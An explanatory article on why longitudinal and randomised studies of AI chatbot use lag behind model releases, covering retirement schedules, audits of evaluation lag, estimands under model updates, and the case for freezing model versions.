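# Longitudinal studies of AI and the pace of model releases

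## Why studies of AI use take longer than models last

A longitudinal study measures the same people or organisations repeatedly over weeks, months or years. Researchers use such studies to learn how regular use of an AI chatbot affects people's skills, habits or jobs, which a single laboratory session can't show. Many of these studies are also randomised trials, which assign participants by lot either to use the AI system or to join a control group that works without it or with a stated alternative. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the AI and not from the kind of person who likes to use it. Such trials are also called human uplift studies, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a methods paper with 33 guidelines for running them.

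Studies of AI use take much of their design from medicine, where a drug stays the same compound throughout a trial. The model behind a chatbot can change several times in the same period.

In an invented study, a research group recruits office workers in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and randomly assigns half of them to use GPT-5 through ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer chatbot. The researchers follow everyone for six months and publish in August 2026, which is an optimistic schedule. The table below compares the study's timeline with real events. Most release dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and one comes from endoflife.date, a community-kept list of software lifetimes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the changes inside ChatGPT. OpenAI publishes a separate schedule for the API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model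 from their own software.

| Date | The invented study | The models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Enrolment begins this month | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Epoch AI |
| October 3, 2025 | Second month of use | OpenAI changes how GPT-5 Instant, the quick-answering form of GPT-5, responds to people in distress, and keeps the name | OpenAI |
| November 13, 2025 | Third month of use | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | Epoch AI |
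| December 11, 2025 | Fourth month of use | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | Epoch AI |
| February 13, 2026 | Use is ending | OpenAI removes GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| March 5, 2026 | Analysis | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 | Epoch AI |
| April 23, 2026 | Writing and peer review | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | Epoch AI |
| June 11, 2026 | Peer review | OpenAI gives notice that GPT-5 will leave the API | OpenAI |
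| July 9, 2026 | Peer review | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol | endoflife.date |
| August 2026 | Publication | | |
| December 11, 2026 | Four months after publication | Shutdown date for GPT-5 in the API | OpenAI |

Anyone who joined after August 13 lost GPT-5 before completing six months. Participants on the free plan lost it much sooner. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options*, OpenAI planned to move free users to GPT-5.1 soon after its launch, while paying users could keep choosing GPT-5 for three months. Free-plan participants therefore spent roughly half of the study on a different model from the one in the paper's title. Not every participant would have noticed, because under the rules in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a conversation begun with a retired model continues with a newer one by default.

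The word "model" can refer to several things. A model version is one particular release. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are two versions in the same model family, a line of versions that share a name and a developer. A snapshot is a version that its provider promises not to change. OpenAI marks its snapshots with a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07. The product is what people open. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model with standing instructions, filters, tools and a menu, and OpenAI can swap the model while the product keeps its name. The menu does not always make the version obvious. When GPT-5.4 was current, OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's menu to show the tiers "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro" first, with individual versions a click further away, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. Retirement is the date after which a provider no longer serves a version through a given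 product or interface, so one version can have several retirement dates.

### Where a study's time goes

Six stages delay a study's results: design, ethical approval, recruitment, exposure, analysis and peer review. The year in the table covers only the last four. To enrol anyone in August 2025, the researchers must have chosen their outcome measures and written their protocol earlier that year, before GPT-5 was out. OpenAI's newest models that spring were o3 and GPT-4.1, so the protocol either named a model that would soon be old or left the choice of model open. Researchers can save time on design by reusing a tested protocol and existing questionnaires. They should probably use some of that time to plan for a change of model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that SPIRIT-AI, a 2020 standard for the protocols of clinical AI trials, already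 requires such a plan.

An ethics committee then reviews the risks to participants. Researchers do not control the committee's schedule, but they can ask it at the start to approve a class of models, so that they do not need an amendment for each new version.

Slow recruitment delays the result and can also change the treatment. Suppose the invented study had needed three months to fill its places. The last people to join, at the end of October, would have finished at the end of April 2026, and those on the free plan would have used GPT-5 for perhaps two or three weeks. Early and late recruits would have received different treatments under the same label. A standing list of volunteers or a class of students fills a study faster, but the sample may not resemble the people the researchers care about. The methods paper lists such convenience samples among the threats to generalising from a trial.

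Researchers can do much of the analysis work before the data arrive by writing the code, running it on simulated data and publicly registering their plan, which leaves less to argue about later. Checking is a poor place to save time, though. The same methods paper cites a finding that about one article in four has a nontrivial coding error, even in fields where researchers must share their data and code. A preprint lets readers see the results without waiting for peer review, but it also means that independent referees haven't yet assessed them. Some journals instead review the design before data collection, which moves part of the work earlier but doesn't remove it.

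Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives an example of the delay. An Oxford University study found that people often got wrong health advice from AI, mostly because of how they asked their questions. Participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By the time Axios wrote about the result, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2. Axios attributes the gap to the time needed for the study, writing and peer review, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

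The remaining stage is exposure, the period during which participants use the AI, and researchers can do little to shorten it. For many outcomes, the passage of time is part of what they are trying to measure. Someone who lets a chatbot draft every report for a week can presumably still write one alone, but researchers studying skill loss need to know whether that remains true after six months. Dependence is hard to distinguish from enthusiasm while the tool is new. Learning also takes time. A student's grasp of a course shows at the end of term, and users get better at asking for what they want and spotting wrong answers, so a first-month result may understate what the tool does for a practised user. Changes in work are slower still, because an employer has to notice that a task has become cheaper before reassigning staff or hiring differently.

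A larger sample cannot replace a longer study. Following 600 people for one month yields as many person-months of data as following 100 people for six months, and it gives a more precise estimate of the first month's effect, but it yields no data on month six. Researchers can try to predict the later outcome from an early measurement, known as a surrogate outcome, but they need evidence that the two are correlated. That evidence has to come from earlier long studies, which used earlier models.

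These delays mainly affect studies of outcomes that build up over time. Researchers can test in a single session whether people reach the right diagnosis with a chatbot's help, and a team with a protocol ready could run that trial soon after a model's release.

### How quickly models change

Even if every other stage of a study took no time, six months of exposure would be long compared with how quickly leading models are replaced. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and counts how long each model stays at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026. The median lead was about seven weeks, so six months of exposure spans between three and four typical leads. OpenAI's o1 had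 the longest lead since GPT-4, at 98 days, and GPT-5 led for 61 days.

In its count, Epoch treats any rise in the score, however small, as a change of leader. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version from the same company, which scored 150.48 to GPT-5's 150.00, with wide and overlapping margins of error. A researcher would have little reason to abandon a trial over half a point. But small gains add up, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader when Epoch made its count, scores 161.29, about 11 points above GPT-5. That is a larger gap than the roughly 7 points between GPT-5 and o1, which came out eight months before GPT-5.

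The index also misses changes that matter to participants. GPT-5.1 scores 149.84, slightly below GPT-5, so it isn't counted among the leaders. Yet it replaced GPT-5 for free users, and OpenAI promoted it partly on its more natural tone, as Thurrott reported. In a study of emotional dependence, a change of tone could matter more than several points on a capabilities index.

For a study already under way, the more practical constraint is the provider's retirement dates, which differ sharply between ChatGPT and the API. In January, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT the next month but announced no change to the API. The next table gives the dates for four models, with the time since release rounded to the nearest month. The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's release notes and the API dates from its shutdown schedule.

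| Model | Released | Retired from ChatGPT | API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | February 13, 2026 (21 months) | January 14, 2027 (32 months) |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | August 26, 2026 (16 months) | December 11, 2026 (20 months) |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | February 13, 2026 (6 months) | December 11, 2026 (16 months) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | March 11, 2026 (4 months) | April 1, 2027 (17 months) |

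The ChatGPT dates above apply to most users, but some groups had different ones. Enterprise customers kept GPT-5 until February 19, 2026, and OpenAI let business and education customers use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until April 3. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying users objected. Four models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and o3 stayed in ChatGPT ten months longer than GPT-5, counting from each model's release, though by the end only paying users could reach it, through a settings menu. Still, GPT-5 was available to ordinary ChatGPT users barely long enough for a six-month study, and GPT-5.1 was not available long enough for one.

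The API gives researchers more time. A team that builds its own chat window on a dated snapshot can keep GPT-5 in place for the whole exposure, and another team has had time to repeat the work. But participants then don't get whatever OpenAI adds to or changes in ChatGPT, so the trial tests a somewhat different product from the one most people know.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in the API and at least three months for specialised variants, while notice for previews may be as little as two weeks. It makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. In practice, notice can be shorter than six months. On October 14, 2026, the company announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity,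 and researchers planning a long exposure period would benefit from asking about this before they enrol participants.

Scientists keep using models for longer than the models typically stay at the top of Epoch's index. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, traced 62 language models through the papers that used them as research tools between 2019 and 2025. Use of a model typically rose after release, peaked and then fell. The peak came after 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and after 1.5 years for those released in 2023. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan, which she defines as the time that use stays above half its highest level. Some of the shortening may come from the cut-off at the end of 2025, because a model released in 2023 could not yet have shown a four-year peak and she had to leave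 out models whose use was still rising. She reports that the result holds when she sets a minimum age for the models. Even 1.5 years is about eleven times the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. Part of that difference must be publication delay, since she counts a model's use only when the paper appears.

### Internal, external and construct validity

Changing models can affect a trial's internal, external and construct validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between the groups comes from access to the AI system. Control group members who use ChatGPT on their phones weaken it, as does an update to the model halfway through the trial. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions of the AI. Construct validity is the degree to which an outcome measure captures what the researchers mean to study. If a study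 of writing skill scores essays that participants wrote with GPT-5's help, the model can raise the scores even if the participants learn nothing.

One remedy in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is to pin the model version, keeping every participant on one snapshot from beginning to end. Pinning protects internal validity because everyone in the treatment group gets the same model. It does not improve external validity, and may reduce it over a long exposure. By February 2026, for example, a participant pinned to GPT-5 was using a model that most ChatGPT users could no longer select. The paper advises reading a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration of people, task and AI system, and stating what further evidence a wider claim would need.

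## How far published evidence lags behind current models

The invented study came out a year after OpenAI released the model it tested, so its evaluation lag is one year. Evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model a study tests and the study's publication. In 2026, several researchers measured this lag in real papers, mostly in medicine. Some measured it in months or days, and one team used points on Epoch's index.

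### Lag in months

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for language model research published between January 2023 and June 2026. They found 11,628 records, of which 5,775 named a model they could date in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026. The invented study would be fairly quick by that standard.

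Some of this growth was bound to happen. ChatGPT was a few months old in early 2023, so no paper on it could have had a lag of 18 months. A model family that gets no new releases also ages by one quarter every quarter. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023. Comparing the growth rate in that scenario with the actual one, they estimate that the move to newer models offset 56% of the ageing.

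The dating method has errors in both directions. Software searched the titles and abstracts for model names and gave each model family the date of its latest release before the paper's publication. A paper that tested the original GPT-4 therefore gets the date of a later GPT-4 release, which makes its lag look too short. For papers that mention only "ChatGPT", the measured lag is probably too long. The software puts them in the same family as GPT-3.5, and the 2,070 records in that family have a median lag of eight quarters. But ChatGPT has run many models since GPT-3.5, so a 2025 paper on "ChatGPT" may have tested a much newer one.

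A much smaller audit, Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), found a shorter lag. It covered 40 papers and preprints from the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the work appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Iacono found candidates with an AI system's help, chose records to cover a wide range of tasks, and coded them all by hand on his own. He makes no claim about how common these lags are in the field as a whole.

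The difference between journals and preprints is consistent with peer review taking up much of the time, although the two groups may also contain different kinds of study. Even preprints could lag well behind, and the newest models in three posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old. The newest model in one journal article was already about 287 days old at publication, even though the article appeared three days after acceptance.

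### Lag in capability

Measuring lag in calendar time misses the difference between a company's best model and a cheaper one released on the same day. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a general index of research, and kept 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. For each paper, they compared the highest-scoring model tested with the highest-scoring model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. Time spent on peer review should therefore not affect this measure.

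Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap between the model tested and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind. The median gap was largest in education, at 12.63 points, and smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09. Across all fields, the gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

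These figures depend heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The next table shows how the median gap changes with this assumption. All three rows use the real test date where a paper gives one.

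| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

The 180 days are an estimate of the time between submitting a paper and publishing it. They exclude the time researchers spend on analysis and writing before submission, so the real interval is probably longer and the real gap smaller. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that give a usable test date and a model with an index score, which is close to the result for an assumed interval of a year.

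The 746 papers aren't a random sample. Among medical papers, 28% give a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers. The papers with readable full text also come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when gaps were smaller. The typical paper seems to test a model behind the frontier, but 10.45 points probably overstates the distance on the day of the test. The upward trend is more secure, because the gap grew by at least 1.83 points a year under every assumption about dates and also grew when either of two other capability scales replaced Epoch's index.

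The audit has other limits. An AI model extracted the data, mostly from abstracts. Two people who independently picked the main model in each of 177 papers agreed 72% of the time. A check on two of OpenAlex's topics suggested that the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers in those topics. The papers it missed were, if anything, further behind.

Both large audits found a growing lag, even though Trišović found that scientists now move on from each model sooner. Both findings can be true, because researchers who switch models sooner will still fall further behind if model releases speed up even more. The 56% offset in the medical audit reflects the same pattern, with researchers moving to newer models but too slowly to keep the lag constant. The studies also looked at different kinds of papers. Trišović counted papers that used a model as a research tool, for example to classify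 documents, while the two audits looked mainly at papers about the models themselves.

### Retired models and missing version names

A later team can still repeat a study of an old model if the model is available and the paper identifies it exactly. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) checked availability in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They used an AI system to find specific models in PubMed abstracts and looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common. This gave them 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers. In 2.9% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out. In 41.6%, the provider had already retired it or was due to retire it within two years of publication.

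For some models the share was much higher. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared afterwards. The overall share is also out of date, because Wolfrath and colleagues listed GPT-4o, with 1,302 papers, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set its API shutdown for January 14, 2027. If all those papers came out within two years of that date, the 41.6% would rise to about 56%.

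The retirement figures come from abstracts only and exclude papers that gave just a bare name such as "ChatGPT". The paper also gives two dates for the end of its search, March 2026 and July 2026. It recommends open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, for work that others will need to repeat. That would solve the problem of access but wouldn't necessarily keep a model in use, because Trišović found that a model's year of release predicted its lifespan in science more strongly than whether its weights were open.

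Many papers don't meet the second condition either. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' audit, half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, compared with 83.4% of comparative evaluations, which test models against each other. Bin Tareaf and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody can tie half of the randomised evidence to a definite version, because their software read only titles and abstracts, and a trial's methods section may well give the version. In an earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, Ko and colleagues found that 96.9% reported the model version, according to Gringras and Salahshoor.

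The standard for identifying a version also matters. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accepted an access date or a setting such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Iacono required a dated snapshot or something equally exact, and only 7 of his 40 records had one. Even an exact name may not show whether the model was set to reason at length before answering, a mode that users can often turn on or off in many recent models. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full texts on such models reported which setting was used. They want a new reporting checklist to close this gap, among others.

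### Whether slow trials or old choices cause the lag

Randomised trials appear to lag further behind than other research. In the medical audit, the median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that trials tested models about 14 months older than those tested in a reference group of other empirical studies.

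The size of that difference is uncertain. The 4.6 quarters come from comparing medians. Comparing averages gives a difference of 1.57 quarters, which is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two results probably differ because trials fall into two clusters, one with very old models and one with fairly recent ones. More than half the trials are in the older cluster, so the median is there too.

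Bin Tareaf and colleagues reject the idea that long trials followed by peer review explain long lags. They call a model family active if its developer released a version in 2024 or later, and discontinued if not. The next table gives their results, with a positive number meaning that a design tested older models than the reference group did.

| Study design | Difference in lag, all families (quarters) | Difference in lag, active families only (quarters) | Share testing a discontinued family |
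|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | +4.62 | +0.02 | 62.1% |
| Reviews | +3.51 | +0.09 | 64.8% |
| Comparative evaluations | −1.12 | −0.28 | 24.9% |
| Preprints | −1.13 | −0.09 | 15.6% |

Among papers on active model families, trials lagged barely more than other studies. The paper concludes that trials are behind because researchers choose old models for them, not because trials take a long time. That would be good news if true, because choosing a newer model is easier than shortening a trial. The paper suggests naming the newest model when registering the protocol, or designing the trial so that the model can be replaced.

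Their comparison can't support that conclusion. It includes only 22 trials of active families, and the authors accept that so few could reveal only a large effect of trial length. But more trials wouldn't fix the main problem, which is how they calculate the lag:

lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the latest release, up to that date, in any family the paper names

This formula does not include the date of the test. Suppose one team tested the original GPT-4 in spring 2023 and another tested a new GPT-4 release in spring 2024, and both published that summer. The first team's model was more than a year old by then, but the formula gives both papers the same short lag because they name GPT-4 and came out in the same quarter. For a model family that is still getting new releases, a slow trial gets a longer lag only if its slowness led the researchers to name a different family. Eleven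 of the 22 trials named GPT-4. The formula would produce a difference of roughly zero whether or not trials are slow.

Separating active from discontinued model families creates a second problem. According to the audit, being discontinued is a fact about a family and not about any study, so the split doesn't sort studies by their lag. But the family a study names depends partly on when the study began. Suppose two teams published in the second quarter of 2025. One began a long trial in mid-2023 with GPT-3.5, which free users of ChatGPT had at the time. The other ran a quick comparison in early 2025 with GPT-4o. Each team picked a model that was widely used when its study began. The audit records the first as a study of a discontinued family and attributes its lag to the choice of model, when the cause was the length of the trial.

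The split also nearly sorts papers by lag. Discontinued families had their last releases in 2023 or earlier, so a paper from the second quarter of 2025 that names only such families must have a lag of at least six quarters. Excluding those papers removes many of the longest lags, including any that slow trials caused, and leaves a group in which long lags are rare for every study design.

The 62.1% may also be too high because some abstracts name models vaguely. Trials were the empirical studies least likely to identify a version in the abstract, and the software treats "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5. Gringras and Salahshoor made a similar assumption. When they let the meaning of "ChatGPT" change with the date, their median gap fell only from 10.45 to 9.01 points, but the effect on the 58 trials could be larger or smaller.

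Choice of model seems to explain part of the lag in the wider literature. In the 746 papers with known test dates, the models were a median of 3.52 points behind on the day of the test, before any delay from writing or peer review. Cost and access may have limited which models those researchers could choose. Gringras and Salahshoor decline to divide the gap among possible causes. Their sample also provides little evidence about trials, most of which must keep a model for weeks or months after choosing it.

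Researchers could settle the question by splitting each trial's lag into the age of the model when the first participant used it and the time from then until publication. The first part reflects the choice of model and any delay before the first session. The second reflects the length of the trial and everything after it. Public trial registers often give a start date, so researchers could do this for the 58 trials by reading the full papers for the exact model version. Until then, it is reasonable to think that both causes matter and that nobody knows how much each contributes.

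### Why an old model does not make a finding wrong

If GPT-4o answered 68% of a set of questions correctly in September 2024, that result remains true whatever OpenAI releases next. Iacono uses this example to show that the problem arises when writers generalize the result to "Large language models achieve 68%". That claim covers a changing group of systems, and a reader in 2026 will take it to include the current ones.

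Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than the model tested. They found that the odds of such a conclusion rise by 23% with each year of publication. They warn that their measure of how far a tested model is behind the frontier doesn't show how far the findings are from the truth. They reran none of the experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

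Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions about AI tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Such a difference would be expected if older models were the main reason for negative results. The gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. The test is not strong, because an AI model judged which conclusions were negative, and its agreement with human judges fell slightly below the standard Gringras and Salahshoor had set in advance. The test also does not show that the negative results would hold up on newer models.

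A gap between two models on a general index is also a poor guide to how much they differ on any single task. A model that scores ten points higher has little room to improve on a task the old model already gets nearly all right, but it might succeed at a harder task where the old model fails. The difference may also be smaller when the result depends on people, because users can leave out important details or ignore correct answers with either model. Iacono expects test scores and rankings to become outdated quickly, and findings about trust or working habits to last longer.

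The frontier isn't always the right comparison. For a hospital that still runs a system built on GPT-4o, a two-year-old trial of that model may be more useful than a new test of a model it doesn't have. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat their analysis against the best model available at a modest price, which would have been closer to what many organisations use, but they dropped the plan because they didn't have data on past prices.

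## What a study measures when the model changes while it runs

In the hypothetical GPT-5 study, participants on ChatGPT's free plan changed models about halfway through, so the results can't show how six months of using either GPT-5 or its successor affects people. The study still measures an effect, but readers can't use the result until the researchers say what it is the effect of.

### Three effects with one name

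"The effect of ChatGPT on writing" could mean several things. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and it specifies the treatment, the people, the period and the comparison. Statisticians define estimands with potential outcomes, the results the same person would get under each possible treatment. Researchers see only one of these results, because nobody can spend the same six months both with and without a chatbot. In a randomised trial, the control group's average stands in for the average the AI group would have scored without AI.

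Suppose participants take a writing test after six months. Y(none) is a participant's score without AI. Y(v1) is the score with version 1 of a chatbot's model throughout, and Y(v2) is the score with version 2 throughout. Y(v1→v2) is the score if the provider replaces version 1 with version 2 during that time. The next table defines three estimands from these scores. The examples assume that each month with version 1 adds 1 point, each month with version 2 adds 2 points, and the update comes after three months.

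| Estimand | Definition, averaged over all participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-version effect | Y(v1) − Y(none) | 6 points |
| Service effect | Y(v1→v2) − Y(none) | 9 points |
| Class effect | w1 × [Y(v1) − Y(none)] + w2 × [Y(v2) − Y(none)] | 9 points |

In the class effect, the weights w1 and w2 add up to 1, and the example sets both to one half. The service effect and the class effect are equal only because the update arrived halfway. If it had arrived after five months, the service effect would be 7 points and the class effect would still be 9.

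The example also assumes that monthly gains simply add up. Someone who had to learn new habits after the update might gain less than 9 points. Researchers therefore can't, in general, calculate the service effect from separate trials of the two versions.

Each estimand suits a different decision. A regulator assessing one release needs the frozen-version effect. An employer buying a subscription needs the service effect, because the subscription includes updates. A claim such as "chatbots weaken writing skills" is about a class of models, and whoever makes it should say which models belong to the class and how each is weighted. Weighting them by number of users, for example, could give a very different answer from weighting them equally.

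### Treatments with hidden versions

Researchers who compare two groups usually assume that the treatment has no hidden versions that would change the outcome. This is half of what the statistician Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption. The other half is that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another participant's outcome. A model update during the study violates the first half if it changes how well participants do.

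VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, worked out what researchers can still learn when a treatment has more than one version. In one of their examples, a patient is assigned to have an operation and then to one of three surgeons, who may not be equally good. A trial of ChatGPT has the same structure, because a lottery decides who gets access and OpenAI decides which model they get.

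To estimate the effect of one version, researchers must know which version each participant received, and they must compare the people who received it with a similar group. Assigning access by lottery doesn't guarantee that the groups will be similar. For instance, if paying users can keep an old model for longer, the people still using it will differ from everyone else in ways that could affect their scores.

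VanderWeele and Hernán show that in a randomised trial, the difference between the group averages is still a valid overall causal effect, even if nobody recorded which version each person received. It compares giving everyone the treatment, in whichever version they would have received, with giving everyone the control condition. But a finding that the treatment works better than the control holds only for the way versions were assigned during the trial, which for a chatbot means the provider's release schedule at the time.

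Their paper also has a counterpart to the class effect. "Exercising at least 30 minutes a day" covers 30 minutes, 31 minutes and so on, so its effect depends on how many people exercise for each length of time. Researchers can fix that mixture in advance and estimate its overall effect. In an AI trial, the most direct way to do this would be to randomly assign participants to several model versions in chosen proportions. That would give the average effect for the versions tested, and applying it to a later version would require a further assumption.

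Long-term use adds another source of variation, because people who start a treatment don't all continue it the same way. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a statistics paper, uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers both mothers who stop early and mothers who carry on for at least three months. The paper warns that such variation can affect how well a result transfers to new settings, in ways that are hard to predict. The description "starting to use ChatGPT" is at least as vague about how people use it afterwards.

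### When an update causes bias

Updating the model in the middle of a trial changes the estimand. Whether the update also biases the result depends on who enrolled before it and who enrolled after.

Suppose 200 people take part in a trial for six months each, half starting on January 1 and half on April 1. The provider replaces version 1 with version 2 on April 1. In the AI group, the January participants use each version for three months, while the April participants use only version 2. The monthly gains are the same as before. Without AI, the January participants would score 50 on average and the April participants 56, perhaps because the later volunteers write more at work.

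| Joined | Control group | AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| April | 56 | 68 | 12 |

First suppose the lottery puts 50 people from each wave in each group. The AI group averages 63.5 and the control group 53, a difference of 10.5 points. This is the average of 9 and 12, so the update has not biased the estimate of the service effect for people with this mix of start dates. The April wave also shows the six-month effect of version 2. The trial can't show the six-month effect of version 1 without further assumptions, because nobody used version 1 for six months.

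Suppose the researchers have bought AI licences that expire soon, so they run an uneven lottery. In January they put 80 people in the AI group and 20 in the control group, and in April they do the reverse. The lottery is still random within each wave. The next table shows what happens if they simply compare the two group averages. The last row shows the opposite pattern.

| Enrolment | AI group | Control group | Difference |
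|---|---|---|---|
| Even in both waves | 63.5 | 53.0 | 10.5 |
| AI group mostly January, control group mostly April | 60.8 | 54.8 | 6.0 |
| AI group mostly April, control group mostly January | 66.2 | 51.2 | 15.0 |

The effect in each wave is larger than 6 points and smaller than 15. Neither figure measures an effect, because the researchers are mostly comparing January participants with April participants, who would have scored differently anyway.

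The estimate would be biased even if the two waves had the same writing ability. If both would have scored 50 without AI, the second row would give 9.6 points instead of 10.5, because too much of the AI group spent three months on the weaker version. In VanderWeele and Hernán's terms, the start date is a common cause of treatment and version, since it affects both a participant's chance of getting AI and the version they get. The researchers therefore have to adjust for it.

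To adjust for this, the researchers compare the two groups within each wave, find differences of 9 and 12 points, and average the differences, weighted by wave size. The result is 10.5 points in every row. This works only if each wave contains people from both groups. If the whole AI group had joined in January and the whole control group in April, no calculation could separate the effect of AI from the effect of the date.

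This pattern can arise without anyone planning it. If people keep dropping out of the control group and the researchers recruit replacements, the control group will contain more late joiners. Participants who dislike losing the old model, as some GPT-4o users did, might also leave the AI group after an update. The AI group would then no longer match the control group, even though the two had been enrolled evenly.

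Researchers can prevent some misreadings by stating in their main result how the service changed during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template sentence with blanks for the population, the form of AI access, the estimated effect, the comparison and the study period. For the January wave, researchers might write that six months' access to the chatbot, with version 2 replacing version 1 after three months, raised office workers' test scores by 9 points compared with no AI. A complete version would also give a confidence interval.

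### What researchers who run these trials report

Researchers often don't know when a model has been updated. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), led from the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. They discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. Biology was the most common subject, and others included cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine.

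One interviewee's team began designing a cybersecurity experiment when public models could run code and install software tools. Later, what appeared to be the same model refused more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier snapshot. Such a change is called version drift if the same model remains under the same name, for example with a new safety filter, and product drift if the provider has put a different model behind the name. Researchers often can't tell from using the model which has happened. The interviewee warned that a team unaware of updates during a three-month study would be comparing "apples and oranges".

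Paskov and colleagues sorted the interviewees' complaints into nine challenges and rated how specific each was to language models. They gave the highest rating, reserved for problems with weak or no precedent in other trials, only to changes in the treatment during a study. They agree that an update may leave internal validity intact if it reaches all participants alike, and that the study then measures exposure to a changing system.

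They are stricter about participants using different versions at the same time, which they count as a threat to internal validity. But VanderWeele and Hernán's result implies that if a lottery decided who got access, the comparison between the AI group and the control group remains sound, although its meaning depends on how the provider distributed the versions. The problem arises when researchers compare participants who got version 1 with those who got version 2, because no lottery decided who got which version. A provider that launches a model in phases could easily create such a split within one AI group.

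The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, found many of them through other interviewees, and spoke to only one person at an AI company. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions. The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong, because they cover several unpublished studies, including three that were not expected to be published.

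The interviewees wanted providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label changes to the model and its surrounding settings. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers could offer old snapshots through secure research environments if they don't want to keep them public. These measures depend on the providers, and sometimes on governments. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model for all customers after a US government directive suspended access for foreign nationals, according to Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*. A study running on Fable 5 that day would have lost its treatment even if the researchers had pinned the version.

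### The case for freezing a version, and what it costs

Freezing a version makes the treatment easy to describe. In the worked example, people who joined in January and April would have used the same model. Freezing the version also lets researchers rule out a new model as the reason if participants gain more in month five than in month two.

These benefits are greatest in long studies. A one-day laboratory session is unlikely to span an update, so recording the model's name and settings once is usually enough. Over six months, an unrecorded change is much more likely.

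Using a fixed model snapshot may not keep everything that matters constant. Researchers who run their own chat window control the standing instructions and tools, but the provider may still apply its own filters. An inexpensive precaution is to send the same test requests every week and save the answers. A sudden rise in refusals would at least show that something had changed and when.

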